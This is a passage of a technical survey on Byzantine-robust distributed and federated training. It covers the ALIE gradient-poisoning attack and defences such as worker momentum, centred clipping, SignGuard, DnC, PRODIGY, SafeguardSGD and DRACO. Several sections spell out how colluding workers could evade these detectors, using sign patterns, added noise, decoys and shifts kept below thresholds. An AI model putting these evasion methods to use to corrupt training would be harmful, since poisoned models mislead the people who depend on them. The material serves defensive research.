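The theorem requires δn ≥ 4(1 + ln T) so that, with a probability of at least one half, there are enough attackers to complete the imitation in all T rounds. For 12 attackers among 51 workers, this condition holds for only seven rounds, but it is far stricter than necessary. The expected number of rare values per round is two, and under the binomial distribution, the chance that more than 12 occur in the same round is about 6 in 100 million. The attackers could therefore keep up the imitation for several million rounds.

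A server that tracks workers' identities can distinguish the two problems, because the rare values come from all 51 workers in turn in problem A but always from the same 12 in problem B. The result therefore depends on fixed identities. If an attacker could corrupt a different set of machines in each round, the server could no longer distinguish the problems, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound would then apply to every method, with or without memory.

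The theorem is presented as a formal version of the argument behind ALIE, but its attackers behave differently. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, about two of them per round send a value five standard deviations from the usual one, whereas ALIE's colluders all send a small shift every round. The honest gradients in problem B are identical, so the attackers have no variance to hide in. The median solves problem B because it ignores the attackers' values, but it fails on problem A, where nobody attacks, because it also ignores the rare honest values.

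The theorem therefore shows that no rule of this type works on every problem. Malinovsky and colleagues also read it this way, and not as a claim that all memoryless algorithms fail on every problem. The theorem does not show that ALIE defeats any particular rule, which has to be determined from the earlier calculations and from experiments.

### What a running average does to the honest spread

With worker momentum, each honest worker i sends

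m_i,t = (1 − β) · g_i,t + β · m_i,t−1

in place of its latest gradient g_i,t. The coefficient β lies between 0 and 1, and the worker needs to store only one extra vector. Written out, the average gives the latest gradient the weight 1 − β, the one before it (1 − β)β, the next (1 − β)β², and so on. These weights add up to 1, so anything that stays constant from round to round passes through unchanged. Independent noise does not. Its variance is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights,

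(1 − β)² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)/(1 + β).

The table applies this to sampling noise, assuming that the model changes slowly. The last column gives the furthest that 12 colluders among 51 workers can push the median in a typical coordinate if honest values are normally distributed. As before, σ is the standard deviation of a single gradient.

| β | Noise variance | Standard deviation | Batch size with the same effect | Average age of the gradients | Largest push on the median |
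|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1× | 0 rounds | 0.39σ |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.23 | 19× | 9 rounds | 0.09σ |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 199× | 99 rounds | 0.03σ |

Colluders who kept shifting by 1σ would now stand out, because they would be more than four of the new, smaller standard deviations from the honest mean with β = 0.9, and 14 with β = 0.99. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore write that momentum exposes perturbations that attackers repeat over time. But the colluders can easily compute running averages of their own honest gradients and measure the smaller spread. If they then shift by the same number of these smaller standard deviations, they are as well hidden as before. All the distances that Krum compares shrink in the same proportion, so in the idealised case it still chooses one of the colluders' 12 identical copies at shifts of up to 1.36 standard deviations. Against attackers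 who adapt, momentum mainly reduces the harm a hidden shift can do and doesn't help the rule to recognise it.

In the one-parameter model, worker momentum reduces the displacement from 5 to 1.15 with β = 0.9 and to 0.35 with β = 0.99. The excess loss is proportional to the square of the displacement, so it falls from 1.25 to 0.066 and 0.006, respectively.

Whether worker momentum limits the attack enough depends on the variance-to-norm ratio. At a ratio of 100 and without momentum, the 12 colluders can push the median by 3.9 times the length of the mean gradient. Momentum with β = 0.9 reduces the push to 0.9 times that length, which is almost enough to cancel the mean, and β = 0.99 reduces it to 0.28 times.

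The protection also takes time to build up. If each worker starts its average from its first gradient, as Malinovsky and colleagues do, the noise variance with β = 0.99 is still 14% of its original value after 100 rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues start from zero, which makes the early vectors too short but gives the first gradient no extra weight. If the true gradient is constant, the ratio of the noise variance to the squared length of the mean vector falls to about 1% of its original value after 100 rounds.

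El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a version without the factor 1 − β, in which each worker sends the sum g_t + βg_t−1 + β²g_t−2 and so on. For β = 0.9, this increases the variance by a factor of 5.3. But if successive true gradients point the same way, the squared length of their sum grows by a factor of 100, so the ratio of variance to squared length falls to the same 5.3% of its original value. The two versions train the model identically if the learning rate is adjusted to match.

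Momentum can also make matters worse. If the model overshoots a narrow valley in every round, the true gradient keeps changing sign, and past gradients cancel even more completely than the noise does. With β = 0.9, the ratio then rises 19-fold instead of falling 19-fold. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured how well each round's honest gradient agreed with earlier ones. The agreement grew for about a dozen steps and then fluctuated between positive and negative. They recommend a high β and a low learning rate, as far as training without attackers allows, and suggest that workers could leave momentum to the server whenever the gradients stop agreeing.

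### Why momentum on the server does not do the same

Most training software applies momentum on the server, after aggregation. This gives the same result as worker momentum if the server takes a plain average, because averaging over workers and over rounds can happen in either order, but the order matters if the server uses a robust rule.

Suppose 12 of 51 workers collude against the median. With server momentum, the server takes the median of raw gradients, whose full spread lets the colluders push each round's output by 0.39σ. The server then averages these outputs over rounds, which removes much of the noise but none of the push. With worker momentum and β = 0.9, honest workers reduce the noise in their vectors before the server takes the median, so the colluders can push the output by at most about 0.09σ. Both methods require the same computation and communication.

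### Centred clipping and the rate of convergence

Karimireddy and colleagues combined worker momentum with a new aggregation rule, centred clipping. The server starts from a reference vector v, normally its own output from the previous round, and updates it by

v ← v + (1/n) · Σ (m_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖),

where the sum runs over all n workers. A worker's vector counts in full if it lies within the radius τ of the reference. Otherwise the server shortens its difference from the reference to length τ. One worker can therefore move the output by at most τ/n. The server can repeat the step, but Karimireddy and colleagues found that one pass was often enough. The work grows in proportion to n, whereas Krum compares every pair of workers.

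Centred clipping discards no worker's vector, so it doesn't raise the colluders' share as Krum and Bulyan do. If the clipping radius τ is large enough to leave typical honest vectors unclipped, it also leaves a shift within the honest spread unclipped, and the rule acts like the plain average. Twelve colluders among 51 workers then move the output by 0.24 of their shift. Unlike the plain average, centred clipping still limits the effect of a very large vector.

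By itself, though, centred clipping is subject to the lower bound, because it stores its last output but not which worker sent which gradient. In tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, accuracy under ALIE dropped considerably without worker momentum, both for centred clipping and for the other robust rules.

With worker momentum there is no such floor when all workers draw from the same data. The proof requires a rule whose squared error is at most a constant times δ times the squared distance between honest vectors. The squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is then at most of the order of

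√( (V/T) · (1/n + δ) ),

which goes to zero as T grows. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n + δ, the same slowdown that Farhadkhani and colleagues found for the trimmed mean with worker momentum. To achieve this rate, workers must set both the learning rate and 1 − β in proportion to 1/√T. For a run four times as long, β would have to rise from 0.9 to 0.95.

The guarantee for centred clipping is numerically weak. It covers at most 10% Byzantine workers, and its constant is 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise. Each pass multiplies their bound on the squared error of the starting reference by 9.7δ, where δ is the fraction of Byzantine workers. The bound therefore falls about tenfold per pass at 1% Byzantine workers, but only 3% per pass at 10%. The clipping radius must also match the spread among honest workers, which the server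 does not know. Malinovsky and colleagues point out that centred clipping therefore does not meet the usual requirement that a rule work without knowing that spread.

### Tests against ALIE

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data. Five of the 25 workers ran ALIE, and this 20% share is twice what the proof covers. Each worker used batches of 32, small enough to give honest gradients a wide spread. The researchers compared centred clipping with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and an approximate geometric median, and ran each experiment at least twice. Momentum generally helped every rule, and higher values of β made training more stable. Centred clipping with momentum nearly matched training without attackers.

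El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared worker momentum with server momentum in 88 settings, varying the attack, the aggregation rule and the learning rate, and ran each setting five times. They used 51 workers on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, with about a quarter or nearly half of them Byzantine. The ALIE attackers saw the honest gradients and shifted by 1.5σ. The momentum coefficient β was 0.9 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10.

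With server momentum and 12 attackers among 51 workers on MNIST, ALIE lowered the best accuracy by about 15 points. With worker momentum, Bulyan lost only about one point. With 24 attackers, worker momentum improved the final accuracy by about five points. Its largest gain was 50 points, for the median on CIFAR-10 with five attackers among 25 workers. Worker momentum did better than server momentum in all the settings except when Krum faced the inner-product attack with the largest number of attackers.

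With server momentum and the higher learning rate, Krum reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10, close to what Baruch and colleagues originally reported. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe Krum's score as a sum of distances, not squared distances. If their code also computes it that way, that would explain why Krum kept vectors shifted by 1.5σ.

*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021), the published version of the study, extended the comparison to six defences and 736 configurations. Worker momentum raised the best accuracy in every case where an attack had lowered it by at least 20%, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%.

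### Double momentum and variance reduction

In a method from 2026, each worker keeps the usual running average and sends a running average of that average. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* proves that the second averaging lowers the noise variance further, by a factor close to two when β is near 1. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation falls from 0.23σ to 0.16σ.

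The second average halves the variance but doubles the average age of the gradients, from 9 to 18 rounds. Ordinary momentum with β ≈ 0.95 would give about the same noise and the same delay, so the lower variance is a weak argument for the second average. The second average matters more for compression, which the method also uses. Each worker sends only the largest entries of the change in its vector, and according to the proof, double momentum reduces the combined effect of compression and noise.

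The tests used ALIE and three other attacks, and 8 of the 20 workers were Byzantine. On a binary classification task with heterogeneous data, the training loss fell faster than with three earlier methods that also compress messages. The experiments do not test ordinary momentum at a higher β with everything else unchanged, so they do not show how much the second average contributes.

Variance reduction addresses the delay directly. A running average lags because its older gradients belong to earlier parameters. To correct this, a worker computes the gradient of the same mini-batch at both the new parameters x_t and the old ones x_t−1, and sends

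m_t = g(x_t) + β · (m_t−1 − g(x_t−1)).

The difference between the two gradients brings the old average up to date. The worker must compute two gradients per round, and the proofs assume that the gradient on each individual mini-batch changes smoothly with the parameters. With this method, Karimireddy and colleagues obtained a bound on the squared gradient that falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). At these rates, making the gradient ten times shorter would take 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 10,000.

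Double momentum with this correction kept the variance of honest workers' messages low even after convergence. Older variance-reduction methods need more computation or memory, because some occasionally compute a gradient on all of a worker's data and others store information for every training example.

### Robust Muon and the cost of too much momentum

Malinovsky and colleagues combined worker momentum with the Muon optimiser. The server first applies a robust rule to the workers' running averages and then makes the Muon adjustment. They set β to 0.9 in their main experiments, but also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with other values. Five of the 25 workers attacked with the shift of about 0.45 standard deviations against the honest mean. They measured the standard deviations on the running averages, so their shift shrank with the spread. The table gives test accuracy in percent after 500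 rounds of training on very heterogeneous data.

| β | Muon, no attack | Muon, attack | Ordinary steps, no attack | Ordinary steps, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.5 | 73.4 | 47.1 | 40.9 |
| 0.7 | 88.2 | 82.7 | 50.6 | 33.9 |
| 0.9 | 88.0 | 74.0 | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| 0.97 | 78.3 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 15.1 |

Under attack, Muon did best with moderate momentum and far worse with β = 0.97 than with no momentum, while ordinary gradient steps did best with no momentum. Muon also lost steadily more points to the attack as β increased, from 2 to 27. Some of each loss may come from having 20 honest workers instead of the 25 in the run without attackers, but that difference is the same in every row.

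The delay explains why accuracy fell at high β even without an attack. In the convergence bound of Malinovsky and colleagues, raising β from 0.9 to 0.97 nearly halves the noise term but multiplies the term for outdated gradients by about 3.5.

It is less clear why the attack itself did more damage. With very heterogeneous data, much of the spread remains after averaging, so the attackers can still hide shifts that are nearly as large. The attack's direction may matter too. Without momentum, mini-batch noise probably changes the sign of the honest mean often, so the attackers often reverse direction between rounds. With momentum, the mean is steadier, so they push in a more consistent direction. This explanation would not apply to ALIE, whose direction does not depend on the sign of the mean, and the comparison of different values of β did not include ALIE.

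Average accuracy also understates the damage. With Muon and β = 0.9, the attack lowered accuracy on the worst of the ten classes from 72.4% to 25.1%, though results varied widely between runs.

The combination gives no general protection against larger shifts either. In another test, the attackers tried four forged vectors on the server's rule in each round and sent the most harmful one. The candidates included shifts of about 4.5 and 13 standard deviations and a reversed gradient five times as long as the honest mean. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5% with Muon, worker momentum and an approximate geometric median, and from 88.7% to 10.0% when plain averaging replaced the geometric median.

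On the TinyStories language model, the size of the shift hardly mattered. With Muon, increasing the shift from about 0.26 to about 8 standard deviations raised perplexity only from 1.920 to 1.938, compared with 1.875 without an attack. The geometric median effectively limited the impact of the large shift, and the small shift did about 70% as much damage while staying within the spread of honest gradients. The experiment did not vary β, so it cannot show how much worker momentum contributed.

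### Workers that rarely take part

The analysis of worker momentum assumes that every worker computes a gradient in every round. In federated learning, a server that samples 50 of 1,000 phones per round reaches each phone about once every 20 rounds. With β = 0.9, the gradients in a phone's running average would be about nine turns old on average, or 180 rounds, and would come from models the server has long since replaced. With a million phones, each phone would wait about 20,000 rounds between turns, so nearly every sampled phone would have either no earlier gradients to average or badly outdated ones.

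A phone that takes part for the first time has no past gradients to average, so it sends a gradient with its full sampling noise. A batch 19 times as large could reduce that noise as much as momentum with β = 0.9. But a phone may not have that much data, and even a gradient on all of its data reflects the habits of one user.

Fixed identities are also harder to ensure in open systems. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance so that attackers cannot pose as someone else or as several workers at once. Registration suits a group of hospitals better than an open project such as Covenant-72B.

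### Differences that averaging cannot remove

Momentum averages away sampling noise but preserves the lasting differences between gradients that come from workers having different data, so colluders can hide within those differences for as long as training continues. If all of V is sampling noise, β = 0.9 lowers the standard deviation to 23% of its original value. If half of V comes from heterogeneous data, it lowers it only to 73%, and raising β to 0.99 lowers it only to 71%. Double momentum and robust Muon also keep the error floor that heterogeneity causes.

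### Attacking the reference point of centred clipping

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura et al.) describes another weakness in centred clipping that attackers can exploit. Centred clipping uses the server's previous output as the reference point for the next round. The server sends workers the parameters before and after each update, so every worker can calculate this output by dividing the difference by the learning rate.

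Colluders who know the reference v and the radius τ can all send v plus the same vector of length τ. The server never shortens it, because it lies exactly at the radius. With a fraction δ of colluders, the output moves by up to δτ in one round. The next reference already contains this error, so the colluders can add to it until the pull of the honest workers balances theirs. If the server leaves honest vectors unshortened, the balance lies at

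δτ/(1 − δ)

from the honest mean. For 12 colluders among 51 workers, this is 0.31τ, compared with 0.24τ after one round.

The harm therefore depends on how closely the radius τ matches the spread of honest running averages. If τ equals the typical distance of an honest running average from the mean, the lasting error is about a third of that distance, and worker momentum keeps it small. If τ is ten times that distance, the error is about three times the distance. Karimireddy and colleagues found that final accuracy hardly changed for τ from 0.1 to 1,000, but their attacks were not designed to exploit an oversized radius.

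As a remedy, Özfatura and colleagues proposed clipping the workers' vectors in successive groups and updating the reference after each group. The attackers then know the first group's reference but cannot calculate later references in advance, because those depend on what honest workers have just sent.

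## What the shift leaves visible, and detectors built on it

A value 1σ above the mean looks ordinary in a single coordinate, because 16% of honest values are higher. But the ALIE attack shifts every coordinate at once. If coordinates vary independently, the chance that an honest gradient is at least 1σ above the mean in each of 100 given coordinates is about 1 in 10^80, and for a shift of 0.36σ it is about 1 in 10^44. The attack therefore hides within the marginal distributions, which describe each coordinate alone, but not within the joint distribution, which also describes how coordinates, workers and rounds vary together.

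The median and the trimmed mean use only the marginal distribution of each coordinate, and Krum reduces all coordinates to a single distance. Several later defences look for traces of the attack in the joint distribution, but most of their published results are for attackers who did not try to evade them. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) designs a separate attack for each robust rule and reports that these attacks break state-of-the-art defences. Good results against ordinary ALIE are therefore weak evidence that a detector will stop an attacker who expects it.

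### The share of positive signs

Suppose each coordinate has standard deviation σ and mean ±0.1σ, so the variance-to-norm ratio is 100. An honest entry is then positive 54% of the time if its mean is positive and 46% if it is negative. Overall, about half the entries of an honest gradient are positive. If the colluders know the mean and add 0.36σ or 1σ, all their entries are positive. If 12 colluders estimate the mean from their own gradients and add 0.36σ, about 87% of their entries are positive. With 80,000 independent coordinates, the honest share would vary by only about 0.2 percentage points between workers, so the difference is easy to detect.

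Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, built the SignGuard defence on this difference. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It discards gradients shorter than 0.1 times or longer than 3 times the median length.
2. It picks a random tenth of the coordinates and calculates each gradient's shares of positive, negative and zero entries.
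3. It groups gradients with similar shares and trusts the largest group.
4. It averages the gradients that pass both tests, after shortening any that are longer than the median.

In the main test, 10 of 50 workers attacked with a shift of 0.3σ. All workers had similar data, and the attackers saw every honest gradient. The table gives the best test accuracy, in percent, on three image datasets and on AG-News, a collection of news articles. DnC is the spectral defence described below.

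| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 99.2 | 89.5 | 93.2 | 89.4 |
| Plain average | 84.5 | 79.8 | 55.9 | 79.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 90.0 | 72.2 | 42.6 | 73.0 |
| Bulyan | 98.9 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
| DnC | 99.1 | 71.8 | 47.4 | 76.6 |
| SignGuard | 99.2 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 89.3 |

On CIFAR-10, SignGuard accepted 95% of the honest gradients and none of the attackers'. With the plain average, accuracy fell by 37 points although the attackers moved the average by only 0.06σ. The ResNet-18 used here was therefore far more sensitive than the small networks in the original experiments. Bulyan did better than the plain average on all four datasets, the reverse of their ranking in the original experiments.

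SignGuard is worse at detecting attackers who reverse their gradients. A ResNet-18 gradient has about as many positive entries as negative ones, so reversing it hardly changes the share of each. SignGuard accepted 39% of the reversed gradients and rejected 31% of the honest ones. A variant that also compares the directions of gradients accepted 10% of the reversed ones.

ALIE's colluders can evade the sign test by agreeing in advance which half of the coordinates to shift up and which half to shift down, and keeping to that pattern in every round. Their share of positive entries then returns to about half, but each shift is as large and as persistent as before. In the one-parameter model, every parameter would end up just as far from its best value. Xu and colleagues leave attacks adapted to SignGuard to future work. The earlier comparison by Mouri and colleagues suggests that such attacks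 would succeed, because XFED, which moves some parameters up and others down, did far more damage under SignGuard than ALIE did.

### The direction that colluders share

Changing the signs of the shift does not hide that all the colluders shift the same way. To find their common direction, a server can project every worker's vector onto a line and measure the variance of the results. If honest noise is independent across many coordinates, the variance is about V/51 along each direction in which the honest gradients of 51 workers differ. Twelve identical copies add

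(12/51) · (39/51) · z²V ≈ 0.18z²V

along the direction of their shift. Including the honest noise along the same line, the variance there is 9.4 times the noise level V/51 at z = 1 and 1.4 times at z = 0.36. Below about z = 0.29 it is less than the noise level, and the colluders' direction no longer stands out.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed the defence DnC (divide-and-conquer) along with their Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks. It draws on robust mean estimation, which estimates averages from partly corrupted data. The server takes a random subset of coordinates, finds the direction of greatest variance, and removes the vectors furthest from the mean along it. When 12 of 51 workers collude by sending the same vector and their direction stands out, each colluder's vector lies 3.25 times as far from the overall mean along that direction as a typical honest vector does. This difference disappears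 as the colluders approach half the workers.

In their experiments, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found DnC 2.5 to 12 times more resilient than earlier rules. Xu and colleagues found cases where it fails. With 10 colluders among 50 workers and z = 0.3, the calculated variance along the colluders' direction is only 0.92 times the noise level, so the leading direction comes from honest noise. The colluders' copies lie near the mean along that direction, so DnC removes only honest vectors and raises the colluders' share. This would explain why DnC did worse than the plain average on three of the four datasets. It did better on the same three against Min-Max, whose shifts are larger and easier to detect, but still reached only 52.9% on CIFAR-10.

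The simplest way to evade a spectral test is to shift less. In the idealised case, 12 colluders among 51 workers must keep their shift below about 0.29σ, and a shift of that size moves a plain average by 0.07σ. The same colluders can move the median by 0.39σ, so DnC greatly reduces the damage, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that even 0.06σ can harm some networks. Colluders can also use some of their group as decoys. In a hybrid attack by Xu and colleagues, half the attackers sent the ALIE vector and the rest sent vectors that made the overall average equal to the ALIE vector. DnC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 36.6%, while SignGuard's stayed at 92.5%.

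The coordinates of real gradients are also correlated, so honest workers vary much more in some directions than in others. An attacker who knows these directions can push along them. Tripathi and colleagues tested such an attack on very uneven CIFAR-10 data, with two attackers among the ten workers in each round. It reduced the average accuracy of a version of DnC that groups the projected vectors from 46.5% to 24.7%. A version that filters vectors by the size of their projections lost only half a percentage point.

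The SpectralKrum defence learns the usual directions from the server's last 50 updates. It runs Krum on the workers' vectors within those directions, then rejects any selected vector whose component outside them is too large. Under the attack with ALIE's formula, its accuracy averaged 48.7%, compared with 50.9% for the filtering version of DnC and 56.4% for the geometric median. Without an attack, SpectralKrum reached only 44.5%. The attack may have raised accuracy because the shift was probably very small, so the attackers sent almost exactly the honest mean.

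A larger shift could exploit the same weakness. SpectralKrum sets its threshold from past aggregated updates, which contain less noise than a single worker's vector. All the honest vectors may therefore fail the test, and the server then keeps the vector with the smallest component outside the usual directions. In the idealised case, a copy shifted by less than 1σ would usually be the one kept. SpectralKrum was also slow, taking 1.3 seconds of computation per round compared with 0.007 for Krum.

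### Copies that are too similar

Sending identical vectors helps colluders get selected by Krum, but a server can also treat that similarity as a warning. PRODIGY, the defence of Ergisi and colleagues, multiplies two scores for each worker. The first is high if the worker's vector is close to the others, leaving out its m − 1 nearest and m farthest neighbours. The second is the spread among the worker's vector and its m − 1 nearest neighbours, divided by the length of their mean. The server ignores the m workers with the lowest products and averages the rest, weighted by their products. If m colluders send identical vectors, the spread among them is zero, so their products are zero.

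In the tests, ALIE attackers saw all honest gradients and chose whichever shift of up to 2σ moved the server's output furthest. The table compares the final accuracy, in percent, of PRODIGY and the best of five other robust rules, all combined with nearest-neighbour mixing. The CIFAR-10 data was divided very unevenly among 20 workers, each taking ten local steps per round without momentum.

| Attackers | ALIE, PRODIGY | ALIE, best other rule | Reversed gradients, PRODIGY | Reversed gradients, best other rule |
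|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (10%) | 69.9 | 53.5 | 60.0 | 71.7 |
| 4 (20%) | 68.5 | 32.0 | 46.5 | 56.9 |
| 6 (30%) | 61.9 | 20.7 | 36.9 | 47.5 |

PRODIGY's advantage against ALIE also held with more workers. On FEMNIST, with 30 attackers among 100 workers and worker momentum, it reached 87.5% accuracy, while the best other rule reached 22.4%. On CIFAR-10, with similar data across workers, single gradient steps and no momentum, three attackers among ten workers lowered PRODIGY's accuracy from 78.5% to 77.4%. Every other rule fell to about 10%, the accuracy of random guessing.

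PRODIGY's weakness is the reversed-gradient attack, which involves no copying. On very uneven data, a reversed gradient can be closer to an honest gradient than another honest gradient is. With worker momentum, even plain averaging did better than PRODIGY against this attack. PRODIGY also needs a good estimate of m. Ergisi and colleagues leave colluders' best response for future research.

Each colluder can respond by adding its own random noise to the shared vector. The noise largely cancels when the server averages the vectors, so the shift remains. But noise also moves each colluder further from the honest workers. To stay as close to honest gradients as those are to one another, colluders must keep the variance of their noise to at most (1 − z²)V. With the most noise allowed at z = 0.36, the squared distance between two colluders is 1.74V, compared with 2V between two honest workers,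 a difference that heterogeneous data could easily hide. At z = 1 the limit is zero, so colluders that add noise must use a smaller shift. The noise also makes colluders easier to find with a spectral test. At z = 0.36, it raises the variance along their common direction from 1.4 to 2.1 times the noise level.

Attackers can also use the penalty against an honest worker. If all m of them copy that worker's gradient, as in the mimic attack, the worker's score falls to zero along with theirs. The attackers give up their own influence but remove the worker's data from training, which matters if no other worker has similar data.

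FedLAW, the defence of Parsa and colleagues, instead gives more weight to workers that agree with the rest. The server raises a worker's weight if the worker's gradient points the same way as the weighted sum of all gradients and the worker reports a low loss. It caps each weight and sets the smallest to zero. This can favour colluders who send identical gradients, because those gradients agree with one another. Colluders may also report false losses. In tests with 200 workers, 10% to 40% of them malicious, FedLAW beat the other rules by 3 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 under some of the cruder attacks. Against ALIE it only matched the best of the other rules. It also needs two exchanges of messages per round.

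### Sums over many rounds

ALIE's persistent shift builds up in a running total of each colluder's gradients. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) bases its SafeguardSGD defence on such totals. The server adds up each worker's gradients over a window of rounds and picks a reference total that is close to those of more than half the workers. It permanently removes any worker whose total is too far from the reference and averages the latest gradients of the others.

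After T rounds, noise has moved an honest worker's total by about √(TV), while the shift has moved a colluder's by zT√V. The distance between a colluder's total and an honest one, divided by the distance between two honest totals, is therefore about

√((1 + z²T)/2).

For z = 0.3 and T = 100, this is 2.2. In the experiment with that shift, honest totals were 5.3 to 6.3 apart at round 100, and colluders' totals were at least 12.5 from honest ones. This agrees well with the formula.

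In this experiment, four of the ten workers were attackers and all workers had similar data. SafeguardSGD caught every attacker within 150 rounds and reached about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, as high as training with the honest workers alone. Krum, the median and the geometric median reached 21% to 22%. On CIFAR-100, SafeguardSGD reached 68%, compared with 5% to 11% for the other defences. Krum is not designed for four attackers among ten, but it did little better with three.

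An ALIE attacker who expects this test must shift far less. The program removes a worker whose total is about 1.5 times as far from the reference as a typical honest total. The formula limits a steady shift to about 0.08σ for its 500-round window and 0.03σ for its 3,000-round window. Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed a different attack to stay just below the threshold. Each attacker reverses its gradient and multiplies it by 0.6. Four such gradients among ten shorten the average to about a third of its honest length without reversing it. SafeguardSGD caught none of these attackers, but accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 68% to 60% on CIFAR-100. With a factor of 0.7, the server caught some attackers and lost little or no accuracy on CIFAR-10.

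Attackers can also concentrate all the deviation a detector allows into a short burst. An earlier method by three of the same researchers added up gradients over the whole run. Against it, attackers who behaved honestly most of the time and then sent reversed gradients at five times their size made training diverge or reduced accuracy to about 10%. SafeguardSGD's shorter window limits such bursts, and its longer window catches slow drift.

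*PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises ALIE and similar attacks for coordinating within each round but neglecting consistency between rounds. ALIE's shift keeps its sign from round to round, so the criticism does not fit it. A more consistent attack should show up sooner in the totals, as long as honest workers' totals stay close together.

Honest workers do not stay close to each other when they have different data, because lasting differences between their gradients build up just as the shift does. If these differences account for a tenth of V, a colluder using a shift of 0.36σ is only about 5% further from an honest worker after 100 rounds than two honest workers are from each other. Without such differences, it would be 2.6 times as far. The server also needs to recognise each worker from round to round and store one or two extra vectors for it. A version that readmits all workers every six passes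 through the data can tolerate occasional changes of identity, and it still performed well against ALIE. But it cannot help when the workers are phones and most take part only once.

### Repeating the computation

All these detectors compare gradients from different data, so an attack can still hide in the variation among honest ones. *DRACO* (2018) removes that variation by having several workers compute gradients on the same examples. The workers send their results in a coded form from which the server can recover the exact sum, whatever the Byzantine workers send. In the simplest version, a group of 2m + 1 workers computes the same gradient and the server accepts the majority's answer. Because honest answers are identical, the server can detect even a shift of 0.01σ.

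The NeurIPS reviewer who raised DRACO asked whether ALIE, the attack of Baruch and colleagues, could break it and, if not, whether DRACO was the right solution. ALIE cannot break DRACO while the number of attackers stays within DRACO's limit, and attackers gain nothing by adapting. But DRACO requires a lot of redundant computation. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), it tolerates (r − 1)/2 Byzantine workers if r workers compute each gradient. For 12 attackers, r must be 25, so 51 workers would process only about as many different examples as two workers normally do.

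The survey also describes a scheme by Gupta and Vaidya that uses less computation. The server repeats the workers' computation only in randomly chosen rounds and removes any worker it catches cheating. Checking 1% of rounds with r = 25 adds 24% to the total computation. Attackers who cheat in every round would last 100 rounds on average, and during that time the server's only protection is plain averaging. Attackers who can return under new identities can repeat the attack after being removed.

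Repeated computation works only if the server can give any example to any worker, which is possible in a data centre but not when phones or hospitals must keep their data private. Different hardware can also produce slightly different results for the same gradient, so a real system would need to tolerate small differences or use strictly reproducible arithmetic.

### Trusted data at the server

A server with trusted data can use FLTrust, which weights each update by the cosine of the angle between the update and the server's own gradient, and gives no weight to updates that point the opposite way. FLTrust does not require an honest majority, but it can give ALIE's updates more weight than honest ones. At a variance-to-norm ratio of 100, an honest gradient has a cosine of about 0.10 with the true gradient. A vector shifted by 0.36σ has a cosine of 0.27, because it deviates less from the mean.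 Twelve colluders among 51 workers would therefore receive 45% of the total weight instead of 24%. In the comparison by Mouri and colleagues, ALIE still did some damage under FLTrust.

A server that compares each worker's total gradient over several rounds would do better. If the true gradient stays constant, an honest worker's noise averages out, while a colluder's shift of zσ persists. After about 1/z² rounds, or eight rounds for a shift of 0.36σ, the honest worker's total points closer to the true direction than the colluder's. This approach, too, requires workers to have fixed identities and similar data.

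Testing whether an update lowers the loss on trusted data has the same weakness as comparing directions, because a single ALIE vector can lower the loss as much as an honest gradient. Zeno, a defence that ranks updates this way, reached only 33% in the experiment by Allen-Zhu and colleagues. It used ten examples per test. Using more would make the scores less noisy, but the shift would still be harmless in a single round. The validator in Covenant-72B uses a similar test and could have the same problem.

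Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, use trusted data to correct updates instead of rejecting them. Their basic correction replaces a worker's update g by

The formula (1 − λ) · g + λ · (‖g‖/‖r‖) · r combines g with a copy of r rescaled to the length of g, where λ = c · (1 − cosine of the angle between g and r).

Here r is the reference direction, and c, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. In the version for Byzantine attacks, r comes from the server's trusted data. With c = 1 and the cosines above, an honest update would keep only 10% of its original content and an ALIE update 27%. The server's gradient would supply most of the result, so much of the protection would come from relying less on the workers.

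A server that relies this heavily on its own data needs enough of it to represent all the clients' data. Xu and colleagues doubt that servers will usually have such data. Tripathi and colleagues add that collecting it would undermine the privacy that federated learning is used to protect.
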